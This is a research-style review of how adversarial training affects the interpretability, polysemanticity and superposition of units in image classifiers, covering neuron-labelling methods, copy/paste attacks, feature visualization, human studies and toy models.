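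Better labelling tools are now available for such a comparison. The method of Zaigrajew and colleagues repeatedly proposes a concept, generates pictures of it and measures the unit's response. In one example, it changed a unit's label from "pool table" to "weightlifting". They tested labels by checking whether a unit responds more to generated images of its label than to control images. An AUC of 0.5 on this test is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, their labels averaged 0.97, compared with 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) proposes a statistical score for polysemanticity and applies it to a pretrained ResNet-50. But no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used automatic descriptions to compare the units of robust and standard vision networks.

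### Descriptions that mix concepts

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, a method that describes each unit with a phrase, because a single word cannot express that a unit responds to two unrelated things. MILAN takes the 15 images that activate a unit most, marks the active regions and looks for a phrase that people would be likely to use for those regions but not for most other units. Its model learned from 60,000 human descriptions of about 20,000 units. Because it uses the active regions, MILAN keeps some of the information about location that CLIP-Dissect discards.

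Hernandez and colleagues used the phrases to look for units that mix concepts. They represented each word as a vector and scored a unit by the largest distance between any two words in its description. "Dog faces and cupcakes" would get a high score. They then removed units from an ImageNet ResNet-18, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and accuracy fell much less than when they removed units at random.

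The comparison partly reflects the units' position in the network. High-scoring units are most common in late layers, while removing units at random also damages early layers, on which all later layers depend. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that polysemantic units matter little.

Word distance is also an imperfect measure of polysemanticity. MILAN labelled one AlexNet unit "noodle dishes", although a person described its images as yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects. The score would miss that such a unit is polysemantic. It would also wrongly flag units like the vertical-rails detector of Mu and Andreas, whose formula only seems to mix unrelated concepts.

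### Pasting in an unrelated object

Mixed descriptions can also predict mistakes. Mu and Andreas studied the last hidden layer of their scene classifier, where each unit has a direct weight to each class. If unit k has activation aₖ and weight wₖ to a class, it adds wₖaₖ to that class's score. Anything that raises the activation by Δ therefore adds wₖΔ to the score, even if it is unrelated to the class.

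They looked for such errors by picking a class, finding the units with the largest weights to it and reading those units' formulas. One unit that contributed strongly to "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". The answer didn't change if the igloo was too small. This fits the way the network averages activations over the image before the last layer, since a small object adds little to the average.

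Mu and Andreas tried the same altered images on three other scene classifiers. The igloo did not fool all of them, which suggests that the error was peculiar to the original network. In another example, a unit for water that is not blue contributed to "swimming hole", and turning the water blue changed the answer to "grotto" in many of the networks. Mu and Andreas attribute such shared errors to a bias in the training images. The water unit has a fairly coherent meaning, so these errors don't require a polysemantic unit.

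Hernandez and colleagues repeated the test with a unit that MILAN described in terms of animals and vehicles. They pasted a military vehicle into a photograph, and the network classified the result as "amphibian", which in ImageNet means an amphibious vehicle. Hernandez and colleagues took it to be an unrelated animal class, but the predicted class was also a vehicle, so this example gives little support to the idea that the unit's mixed meaning caused the error.

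These demonstrations use a few hand-picked images, so they don't show how often the method works. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, ran a larger test on the units of CLIP itself. They described each unit by a small set of words and looked for words that the units associated with the wrong class. For example, if "elephant" pushed CLIP towards "dog", a generated picture of a cat with an elephant might lead CLIP to classify it as "dog".

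Across five pairs of classes, 5% to 23% of the generated images fooled CLIP. When Gandelsman and colleagues chose units at random, at most 1.3% did. When they ignored the units and chose words by their similarity to the difference between the two classes, at most 5% did. The descriptions therefore contain information about what will mislead the model, although most of the images failed to fool it.

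Researchers can also find such errors without describing any unit. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) generated artificial patches that fooled an ImageNet classifier. They then searched about 265,000 natural images for those that produced similar activations across a whole late layer. This method reproduced all nine earlier ImageNet examples they knew of, including those of Hernandez and colleagues. An effective patch may therefore work through small contributions from many units, so its success does not show that a polysemantic unit is the cause.

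The search also shows that few of these attacks work reliably. When the network already tended to confuse the original and target classes, 6.9% of the selected patches worked at least half the time. For attacks from clothing to traffic objects, such as from a cardigan to a fire engine, only 0.1% did. Casper and colleagues suggest that some successes come from the training data, such as a cat that makes the network mistake an envelope for a carton. Others, such as an orange car that makes the network answer "fiddler crab", seem to come from how the network represents images.

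Polysemantic units are therefore one plausible cause of such mistakes, but these studies do not show that a network with fewer of them would be harder to fool. Resistance to small perturbations also does not imply resistance to pasted objects. A pasted igloo changes many pixels by far more than the 8/255 that Khan and colleagues allowed in training. To test whether robust units are less polysemantic in this sense, one could describe the units of a standard and a robust network in the same way, paste in the objects that the descriptions suggest, and compare how often each network changes its answer. Both networks would have to recognize the objects equally well, since a robust network that failed to recognize igloos would also rarely change its answer.

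## Synthesized images and tests with human observers

Network dissection and CLIP-Dissect label a unit by the photographs that activate it. Another approach is to synthesize an image that strongly activates the unit and see whether people recognize anything in it. These images are the main evidence for the view that adversarial training gives networks cleaner features.

*Feature Purification* (2020) states this view most plainly. According to its theory, ordinary training adds "dense mixtures" to a network's features, and these look meaningless to people. Adversarial training removes them, leaving the features more "pure". For evidence from deep networks, the paper compares images synthesized from a standard and a robust ResNet-34.

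Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, argue from human perception instead. Small perturbations make no difference to people, so Engstrom and colleagues expect a network that has learned to ignore them to use more of the features that people use. They call adversarial training a prior, meaning an assumption about what good features are like, which the designer builds into training.

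### Why standard networks produce noise

Feature visualization starts from some image x₀, such as random noise or a photograph, and looks for the change δ that makes a chosen unit most active:

maximize over δ: R(x₀ + δ)ᵢ.

Here R(x) is the activations in the last layer before the output, the layer that Engstrom and colleagues studied. In a ResNet-50, component i of R(x) is the average of one unit's activation map. The program searches for δ as a PGD attack does, with the unit's activation in place of the loss.

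The result is similar too. On a standard network, Engstrom and colleagues could easily find images that activated a unit strongly, but many looked meaningless or hardly different from the starting image. This is probably because many tiny changes add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued for adversarial examples. If so, the quickest way to activate the unit is to add a faint pattern across the whole image, and the program reaches that pattern long before it produces anything like a dog.

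The usual remedy is regularization. Some programs randomly shift or rotate the image between steps, so that patterns that depend on exact pixel positions stop working. Others search only among realistic images, or smooth the gradient. The pictures look better, but Engstrom and colleagues object that a viewer can no longer tell which parts come from the network and which from the regularizer. They also point out that even with regularization, pictures made for the last layer of GoogLeNet had shown no consistent concepts.

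### Pictures from a robust network

Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-50s against PGD with an L2 budget of 3, the same settings as Chen and colleagues. Most of their results come from Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. They repeated the visualizations on the full ImageNet and got nearly the same results.

They then maximized units directly, without regularization. On the robust network, this produced easily recognizable patterns. A given unit tended to produce the same pattern whether the program started from noise or from a photograph, and the pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. When they stopped the program early, it added the pattern, such as "stripes" or "red limbs", to a photograph and left the rest recognizable.

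The robust network's lower accuracy probably does not explain the difference. On Restricted ImageNet, it classified 92.4% of clean images correctly and the standard network 98.0%, a much smaller gap than on the full ImageNet.

The effect also extends far beyond the perturbations used in training. The program took 200 steps of length 1, so it could move an image up to 67 times as far as the limit of 3 used in training. Adversarial training does not directly constrain how the network behaves at that distance, but the patterns were still recognizable.

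This evidence is limited because it consists of pictures. Some figures show units drawn at random, and others show units that Engstrom and colleagues selected. They did not count how many of the layer's units gave a recognizable picture or test whether other people could say what the pictures showed. For the comparison with test photographs, they printed only the three photographs that most activated each of two randomly chosen units.

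The synthesized images are also compatible with the labelling studies. Stripes are a recognizable pattern, but network dissection would probably label a unit that produces them as a texture unit. A robust network could therefore have fewer object detectors than a standard network and still produce clearer images.

Other researchers soon put such units to practical use. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) uses the last-layer units of a robust ResNet-50 to describe the mistakes of image classifiers, including standard ones. To explain a unit, the method shows the user six photographs that strongly activate it. The photographs alone can be ambiguous, so the method adds heatmaps of where the unit is active. The heatmaps can be ambiguous too, so it also shows, alongside each photograph, a version altered to activate the unit more.

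### Asking people to predict a unit's response

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether synthesized images help people predict what a unit will do. They compared nine networks, including a standard and a robust ResNet-50.

In each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one that activated the unit strongly and one that activated it weakly, and had to identify the strongly activating one. The screen also showed nine reference images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These references were photographs in the natural condition and feature visualizations in the synthetic condition. The score is the share of correct choices, and guessing gives 50%.

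For each network, Zimmermann and colleagues chose 84 units by repeatedly drawing a layer at random and then a unit from that layer. This gives early layers as much weight as the much wider late ones. Engstrom and colleagues, by contrast, looked only at the last layer before the output. At least 63 people per network each completed 40 trials, so each unit received 30 responses. The study collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed checks for attention and understanding.

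The best settings for synthesizing pictures for one network can work poorly for another, so Zimmermann and colleagues took care to make the pictures comparable. They optimized each picture for at least 2,500 steps and stopped when progress slowed. They also rewarded differences among each unit's pictures, so that the pictures for a polysemantic unit would show more than one of its meanings. For each unit, they searched for the largest such reward that still gave pictures at least as activating as the most activating photograph. They found no method they trusted for the two vision transformers, so only seven networks have a score in the synthetic condition.

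With synthesized references, people did substantially better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one, a statistically significant difference. They also did significantly better on the robust network than on every other network except GoogLeNet. These results confirm, with outside observers and randomly chosen units, that adversarial training improves feature visualizations.

With photographs as references, all the networks scored about 80%. Most of the differences between pairs of networks were not significant, and Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that the nine did not differ in interpretability enough to matter in practice. The robust network's advantage was with synthesized images, but photographs were far more helpful than synthesized images for every network tested with both, including the robust one. Average scores with synthesized references ranged from roughly 55% to 75%.

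The study could have missed a small gain or loss from adversarial training in the natural condition. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of units to detect a gap of 10 percentage points, the size they had seen between GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50 in a pilot with members of their laboratory. Scores in that pilot had a standard deviation of 15 points. If the same holds for the 84 units of each network in the main study, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two networks is about 4.5 points.

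Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. With photographs, confident answers were more often correct for almost all networks, but with synthesized images this was true of two networks at most. A synthesized image that looks meaningful can therefore mislead the viewer about the unit, which is a reason not to rely on printed examples alone.

### What the task leaves out

The task covers a very small part of a unit's behaviour. Zimmermann and colleagues took the 200 training photographs that activated each unit most, used the top 180 as possible references and drew the strongly activating test photographs from the other 20. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, so the strongly activating photographs in the task all come from the top 0.016%.

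They also ran harder versions of the test, in which the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's responses. Even at the 99th percentile, scores dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell close to chance with synthesized images. The units people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood in the harder versions.

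These harder versions used only the standard ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method, so it is unknown whether the robust network's clearer pictures help people predict anything beyond its most extreme responses.

A high score does not require a monosemantic unit either. Suppose a unit's reference images show five cats and four cars, and one of the test photographs shows a cat. The participant can easily choose correctly, and a unit that responds only to cats would score no higher.

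The task may also favour photographs because viewers can match them without understanding the unit. As Zimmermann and colleagues note, the photographs that most activate a feather unit will mostly show birds, so a viewer cannot tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or sky. But the test photograph will probably show a bird too, and the viewer can match it to the others without knowing which feature the unit responds to. A synthesized image of feathers alone might describe the unit better and still be harder to match.

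In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found another shortcut. They repeated the natural condition for two of the networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about what the unit responds to. Participants should have fallen to chance, 50%, but they scored 60.0% on the standard ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, presumably by recognizing which test photograph resembled the weakly activating references and choosing the other one.

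Accounting for the size of this shortcut changes the ranking. In the original study, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its baseline and the transformer about 26 points above its own.

Colin and colleagues did not measure a baseline for the robust ResNet-50, so part of its advantage with synthesized images could come from the same shortcut. The weakly activating references in that condition were also synthesized, and if adversarial training makes them clearer, observers can more easily rule out the wrong photograph. To explain the gap, the shortcut would have to be larger in the robust network than in the standard one, which nobody has tested.

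Colin and colleagues propose two tasks that people cannot solve by eliminating a wrong option. In one, people click on the part of a new photograph where they expect the feature to be active. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The researchers have so far applied both tasks to six vision transformers, none adversarially trained.

### A clearer picture of the same unit

Zimmermann and colleagues found that adversarial training clearly improved people's understanding of units from synthesized images, but they found no clear gain with photographs. If the training made units simpler, understanding would be expected to improve with both. Adversarial training may therefore improve the synthesized image of a unit without much changing the range of photographs that activate it.

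Adversarial training could make a unit's synthesized image easier to recognize without making the unit specific to one concept. Suppose that changing an image by an L2 length of 1 can raise a unit's activation by 10 if the change is a faint noise pattern, but only by 1 if it adds part of a cat's face or part of a car. Feature visualization will then produce noise. If adversarial training reduces the response to the noise pattern from 10 to 0.1 and leaves the other responses unchanged, feature visualization will produce a cat or a car instead. The picture will be much easier to recognize, but the unit will still respond to both cats and cars.

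Ordinary photographs contain very little of the noise pattern, so the same photographs activate the unit before and after. Network dissection would give the unit the same label in both cases, and people shown photographs as references would do equally well.

This unit has become purer in the sense used in *Feature Purification*, because it has lost a component that means nothing to people, but it is as polysemantic as before, because it still responds to two unrelated things. Much of the apparent conflict between the two kinds of evidence could come from using "clean" to mean both free of such noise and responsive to only one thing. Researchers have used toy models to study the separate question of whether the noise components come from superposition.

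Engstrom and colleagues got consistent results from different starting images, which is some evidence against a second meaning. If a unit responded equally to cats and cars, some starting images would probably lead to a cat and others to a car. But gradient ascent follows whatever raises the activation fastest. If the unit responded to cars 0.7 times as strongly as to cats, the program might produce a cat nearly every time, and the response to cars would go unnoticed. A synthesized image shows one way to activate a unit but can't rule out others.

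Zimmermann and colleagues rewarded differences between the synthesized pictures for a unit, which makes a second meaning of the unit more likely to appear. Researchers could show people such a set for each unit and ask how many unrelated things it contains. Comparing the answers for a standard and a robust network would address polysemanticity much more directly than having people choose between two photographs, which doesn't measure the number of meanings.

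Units' scores in the two conditions also suggest that how clear an image is differs from how understandable the unit is. In a few networks, units that people understood well from photographs tended to be understood from synthesized images too, but the correlation was moderate, and there was no general trend across networks. If both conditions mainly measured how simple a unit is, the scores should have agreed more closely.

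Synthesized images from robust networks also remain unlike photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) tested a program that distinguishes feature visualizations from natural images by the activations they cause. It was right 99.19% of the time on a robust ResNet-50. A network can therefore process the two kinds of image differently, and if it does, a unit's visualization would be a poor guide to how the unit behaves on photographs. The paper demonstrates this risk by modifying a robust network so that all the units in a layer produce the same visualization. Because the modification was deliberate, it doesn't show that ordinary adversarial training has this effect.

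However, the same paper reports that the difference in activation between synthesized images and photographs is smaller in a robust network than in a standard one. It also reports that the best photograph activates some of the robust network's units slightly more than the synthesized image does. This supports the claim that adversarial training removes some, but not all, of the unnatural ways to activate a unit.

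### Automated stand-ins for human judgement

Tests with people are expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, for example, spent about $12,000 to test 767 units. Several researchers have therefore tried to replace the participants with a measure of image similarity. An early measure, from *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), predicted people's choices moderately well in the early layers of ResNet-50, with an AUC of up to 0.71.

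Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, did better with DreamSim, a similarity measure fitted to human judgements. They use the same task. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating test photographs, E⁺ and E⁻ the two sets of references, and s(q, E) the average similarity between a test photograph and a set. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

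p = σ( α · { [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)] } ),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets how confident the estimate is. The probability is high when each test photograph resembles its own set of references more than the other set. A unit's machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 such tasks.

The score's correlation with human scores is 0.98 across networks and test conditions and 0.80 across individual units. The highest possible correlation across units is about 0.82, because 30 responses per unit give only a rough estimate of the true human score. The score also correctly predicted which units people would find easier. In each of two networks, the researchers picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units that nobody had yet tested, and new participants did much better on the high-scoring ones.

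They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as references. The robust ResNet-50 has a lower average score than the standard ResNet-50, and its least interpretable units, measured by the 5th percentile of the scores, also score lower. The differences are probably small, since the averages of all 835 networks lie between about 0.80 and 0.91.

Among the 835 networks, those with lower ImageNet accuracy tend to have higher interpretability scores. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also scored a ResNet-50 after every epoch of ordinary training. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first epoch, then declined as accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which people find easy to understand, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

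Khan and colleagues found that the robust network's labels resemble those of an earlier stage of ordinary training. If the resemblance extended beyond the labels, the robust ResNet-50, which is less accurate, should score higher than the fully trained standard network. It scores lower, so adversarial training does something other than stop a network's development early. The two studies used different datasets and measures, which limits the comparison.

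In a harder version of the automated task, the test photographs come from the 2nd and 98th percentiles of a unit's responses. The robust ResNet-50 then scores higher than the standard one, reversing the earlier result. About 25,000 training photographs activate the unit more strongly than one at the 98th percentile, so this version covers a much wider range of the unit's behaviour than the top 200.

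This is the best sign from natural images that robust units might be more consistent. A unit will score well on the harder version of the task if the images that activate it moderately resemble those that activate it most strongly, and badly if, for example, it responds strongly to dogs and moderately to cars. But the human data for harder tasks don't include the robust network, so they provide no direct check on its score.

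The higher score could also reflect units that are simpler rather than purer. The photographs that activate a blue-sky unit will look alike over a wide range of activation levels, and robust networks appear to have more such units. Even an untrained ResNet-50, whose units depend heavily on colour, scores above chance.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes a more direct measure of polysemanticity, which scores whether the images that activate a unit contain several distinct meanings. It also describes user studies that compare its measures with people's judgements. Computing such a score for both ResNet-50s could show whether the robust network does better on the harder task because its units have fewer meanings.

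## Superposition and robustness in toy models

Nobody has a complete list of the features an ImageNet network represents, so it is hard to tell whether adversarial training changes how many features there are, how much they overlap, or only how well they align with units. In toy models, the features are known because the researcher chooses them. In the most-studied toy model, superposition makes a network easier to attack, and adversarial training reduces superposition, partly by making the network drop features. Extending these results to the units of an image classifier requires several assumptions.

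### A hundred features in twenty dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built a small network whose only task is to compress a list of numbers and rebuild it. Each number is the strength of one feature. It is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. They tried several sizes, and later studies used 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions. The network computes

h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

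Here x is the list of 100 strengths, W is a matrix with 20 rows and 100 columns, h is the vector of 20 hidden activations, and b holds one bias per feature. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and the rebuilt list x̂. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. Before the ReLU, the rebuilt value of feature i is

|Wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the other features j. The first term carries the feature itself, and the sum is interference.

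Without the ReLU, the network would never gain by representing more than 20 features. A case with two features and one dimension shows why the ReLU matters. Let W = (1, −1), an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues call an antipodal pair. Then h = x₁ − x₂ and, with zero biases, the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is active, with strength 0.8, the outputs are correctly 0.8 and 0, because the interference with the second feature is negative and the ReLU removes it. If both are active, with strengths 0.8 and 0.3, h is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, which are both wrong.

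Sparse features encourage superposition because they make the pair's error smaller than the error from ignoring one feature. If each feature is active 10% of the time, both are active in only 1% of inputs, and the pair's average squared error is about 0.003. Ignoring one feature and always guessing its mean gives an error of about 0.031. If both features are always active, the pair's error is 0.33 and the error from ignoring one is 0.083, so the network does better by ignoring one.

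As sparsity rises further, the toy models represent still more features, in arrangements such as triangles and pentagons. Some of the interference between features is then positive, and a negative bias removes it if it is small.

To measure superposition, researchers divide the squared norm of W by the number of hidden dimensions m:

features per dimension = ‖W‖² / m.

The squared norm, ‖W‖², is the sum of the squared weights, which equals the sum of the squared column lengths. In a trained toy model, a column's length is near 1 if the network represents its feature and near 0 if it doesn't, so ‖W‖² is roughly the number of represented features. If the network represents 40 features in 20 dimensions, the measure, ‖W‖² divided by the number of dimensions, is about 2. Any value above 1 indicates superposition.

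*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) points out that this measure depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight would quadruple the measure without adding a feature. In the toy model, the same matrix compresses and rebuilds the input, so doubling the weights would ruin the reconstruction. But smaller changes are possible. If every column shrank by 10%, features per dimension would fall by 19%, although the network would still represent every feature.

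### How small overlaps add up

Suppose a target feature has a direction of length 1 and overlaps with each of 50 other features by 0.1. If one of them is fully active, it adds 0.1 to the target's reconstructed value. A bias of −0.2 is enough to cancel this interference, so the ReLU outputs zero.

Suppose an attacker can change the 50 features by a total L2 length of 1. The attacker does best by raising each feature by 1/√50, or about 0.14. Together these changes move the target by 50 × 0.1 × 1/√50 ≈ 0.71. After the bias, the network outputs 0.51 for the target, although the target is absent. A random change of the same length moves the target by only about 0.1, because its positive and negative parts mostly cancel, and the bias usually removes what remains.

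The effect of the coordinated change grows with the square root of the number of overlapping features, so 200 features would move the target by 1.41. This is the L2 version of the calculation by Goodfellow and colleagues for a linear unit, with overlaps in place of the unit's weights. In a network without superposition the overlaps are zero, so the attacker can make the target appear only by changing the target feature itself.

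The attacker in this example sets each feature directly. Someone attacking an image classifier can only change pixels, and there may be no small change that raises 50 chosen features at once. But in a deep network, the attacker can exploit interference at several layers.

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea with perturbations 10% as long as the average input. For very sparse inputs, most of the ReLUs output zero, so the attack had no gradient to follow. They therefore calculated the best attack on each output directly and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

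*Toy Models of Superposition* also reports a brief experiment with adversarial training. The training reduced superposition, but eliminating it took perturbations with a norm 80% that of the input. The researchers were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

### Changing superposition, then changing robustness

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the relationship between superposition and robustness in both directions. They first trained 30 toy models on data of different sparsity, with between 10% and 100% of features active. Their main attack adds a little noise to avoid the gradient problem, then takes one gradient step, again with a budget of 10% of the average input length. They compared each model's vulnerability with that of the model trained on the densest data, because that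 model has no superposition.

Vulnerability to adversarial attacks rose with the number of features per dimension. The correlation was about 0.99 for attacks calculated using Elhage and colleagues' method. For the gradient attack, vulnerability dropped temporarily where models arrange their features in antipodal pairs. Gorton and Lewis did not expect this drop and do not explain it.

This experiment is weakened by the fact that sparsity changes the data as well as the model. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should bias the experiment against their result, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs active for an attack to pass through. That is reasonable, but models trained on sparser data also represent more features, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of overlap between features from the effect of having more features to disrupt.

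Gorton and Lewis then trained new models on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. At a given sparsity, these robust models had fewer features per dimension than the standard ones. In one pair of models they examined closely, mean interference between features was about twice as high in the standard model as in the robust one. Adversarial inputs activated many interfering features in the standard model, but in the robust model they activated about as few as clean inputs did.

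This comparison is better controlled, because the two models learn from the same features at the same sparsity. Gorton and Lewis explain the result by the difference between average and worst-case interference. An overlap between two features that rarely occur together causes little interference on average, so ordinary training does little to remove it. Adversarial training penalizes the same overlap heavily, because the attacker can deliberately activate both features.

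Interference can fall without the model representing fewer features. If every column of W became 29% shorter, all the overlaps would halve without any feature disappearing or any angle changing. Gorton and Lewis also found that the robust models kept very similar arrangements of features, so adversarial training does not seem to reorganize the features completely.

Many robust models were also harder to attack than their features per dimension would predict. Adversarial training must therefore change something besides the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis suggest that some arrangements of features are harder to attack than others with the same amount of superposition. They also report indirect evidence from sparse autoencoders that adversarially trained ResNet-18s have less superposition, but they can count features directly only in the toy model.

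### Which features a robust model drops

In a toy-model study, Elimadi examined individual columns of W to find out which features, if any, disappear. The study used the same network and training mixture as Gorton and Lewis, at sparsities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90. A feature counted as dropped if its column was shorter than 0.01. The robust model dropped more features than the standard model at all four sparsities.

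Elimadi's explanation is that the robust model drops "non-robust" features. Andrew Ilyas's group introduced the term for patterns that help a classifier on clean images but that small perturbations can disrupt. However, all 100 features in this experiment have the same distribution, so none is inherently more fragile than another. The model probably drops some of them because this reduces interference with the rest, and which ones it drops depends on chance during training.

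Elimadi made 30 of the features strong by multiplying their values by 6, and the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. The robust model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity. The standard model dropped none at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90.

The numbers chosen for the experiment make this striking match likely. In Elimadi's data, the value of an active feature before scaling lies between S and 1, so at a sparsity of 0.88 an active strong feature averages about 5.6 and an active weak one about 0.19. An input has 3.6 active strong features on average, which gives it a typical length of a little over 10. The attack budget is a tenth of the average length, or about 1.

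| At sparsity 0.88 | Strong features | Weak features |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 30 | 70 |
| Typical value when active | 5.6 | 0.19 |
| Largest possible value | 6 | 0.2 |
| Attack budget as a multiple of the largest value | 0.17 | 5 |

The attacker can therefore change a weak feature by five times its maximum value. In a typical input, all the active weak features together have a length of only about 0.5, so the attacker could erase them all and still have most of the budget left. The same budget changes an active strong feature by at most about a fifth. Because such an attack can completely overwrite the weak features, a robust model gains little by keeping them.

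The weak features also matter much less for the reconstruction. Because errors are squared, omitting a strong feature adds 900 times as much to the loss as omitting a weak one. This cannot be the only reason the robust model dropped the weak features, since the standard model kept them at the two higher sparsities. But the experiment does not separate the effect of their fragility from that of their low importance. Giving errors on weak features 900 times the weight would make the two groups equally important. Varying the attack budget would show whether the robust model starts to drop features when the budget reaches their size.

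The threshold for calling a feature dropped is another reason for caution. A column of length 0.02 counts as representing its feature, even though it passes on only 0.0004 of the feature's strength. The standard model may therefore represent some of its weak features very faintly.

Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more with other features than the retained ones did. But the calculation first rescales every column to length 1. A dropped feature's column is shorter than 0.01, so its actual interference is at least 100 times smaller than the reported value. The finding therefore does not show that the dropped features were causing harm.

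The choice of sparsities also limits the result. Elimadi excluded sparsities of 0.7 and below, where both models drop most features, and 0.98 and above, where both keep all of them. The four values come from the range where the robust model consistently drops more. Even in the toy model, adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features, but the experiments show that it can, and that it removes the weak features when an attack can overwhelm them.

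### What fewer features would mean for units

If image classifiers behave like the toy models, a drop in the number of features per unit could explain both the loss of object detectors and the cleaner appearance of robust units. Suppose a layer has 20 units and 60 features, three per unit, and adversarial training removes the 40 most fragile features, leaving one per unit. A unit that used to respond to dogs, cars and stripes might then respond only to stripes.

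Network dissection might label this unit "dog" before adversarial training and "striped" afterwards, which would count as one fewer object detector and one more texture detector. An image synthesized to activate the unit would become clearer because it would show only stripes. The unit would also be less polysemantic. The decrease in concept detectors and the decrease in polysemanticity would then have the same cause.

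Chen and colleagues found a shift from dog units to sky units, which is consistent with this account because dog features that depend on fine fur would be among the most fragile.

However, the toy experiments do not measure whether individual units are polysemantic. The hidden layer has no ReLU, so its units are not a privileged basis, and rotating all the columns of W together leaves every output unchanged. A robust toy model could therefore represent just 20 orthogonal features and still mix several of them in every unit.

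Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer. In this version, many features aligned with single units, and the units became more polysemantic as sparsity rose. Adversarially training it would show whether dropping features leaves individual units with fewer meanings. Gorton and Lewis, and Elimadi, used only the version without the hidden ReLU.

Superposition can also decrease while polysemanticity increases. Dropout encourages a network to spread each feature over several units, and earlier research found that this makes units more polysemantic. Yet Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced the estimated number of features in small networks by up to half. They suggest that the redundant copies leave less room for other features. If adversarial training also made networks store features redundantly, a robust network could have fewer features and more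 polysemantic units.

Unlike the toy model, which has to reconstruct a fixed list of 100 features, an image classifier can learn new features in place of the ones it loses. It only has to find the right class, so it may replace a fragile feature with a more robust one. The number of labelled units in Dong and colleagues' networks rose after adversarial training, which may reflect such replacement. Bereska and colleagues estimated the number of features in small image classifiers and found that adversarial training could raise or lower it.

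### Sufficient but perhaps not necessary

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly that superposition can cause vulnerability in a classifier. In its synthetic task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network compresses the input into m dimensions, then computes a score for each of k classes. If m is smaller than k, the class directions have to overlap.

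The researchers knew the exact rule for the right answer, so they could recompute that answer after each attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the right one. Attacks succeeded when m was smaller than k. When m equalled k, the network learned class directions at right angles to one another, and none of 1,000 attempts succeeded.

In another test, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class direction at right angles to all the others, while the rest overlapped. Attacks that moved an input between two of the overlapping classes did not change the evidence for the non-overlapping class. This test ties the attacks to overlap more directly than Gorton and Lewis's experiments do, because it compares classes within one network.

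Stevinson and colleagues also derived the best attack from the network's weights. If W_e is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_s and w_t are the directions for the original and target classes, the best L2 perturbation is proportional to

W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s).

The attacks PGD found pointed in nearly this direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This agreement is limited evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability. As Shi and colleagues note, the formula alone does not identify superposition as the source, since it holds for any linear network of this form, including one whose class directions do not overlap.

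Stevinson and colleagues say their experiments show that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary. A network without superposition could therefore still be easy to attack. For example, the linear unit of Goodfellow and colleagues is vulnerable even though it has a single output, so no features share its representation.

Experiments with image classifiers suggest the same. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, then tested whether an attack's changes to the pixels had more effect on classes whose directions overlapped more with the attack's direction. They left out the original and target classes because an attack changes those scores by design. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between overlap and effect was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class.

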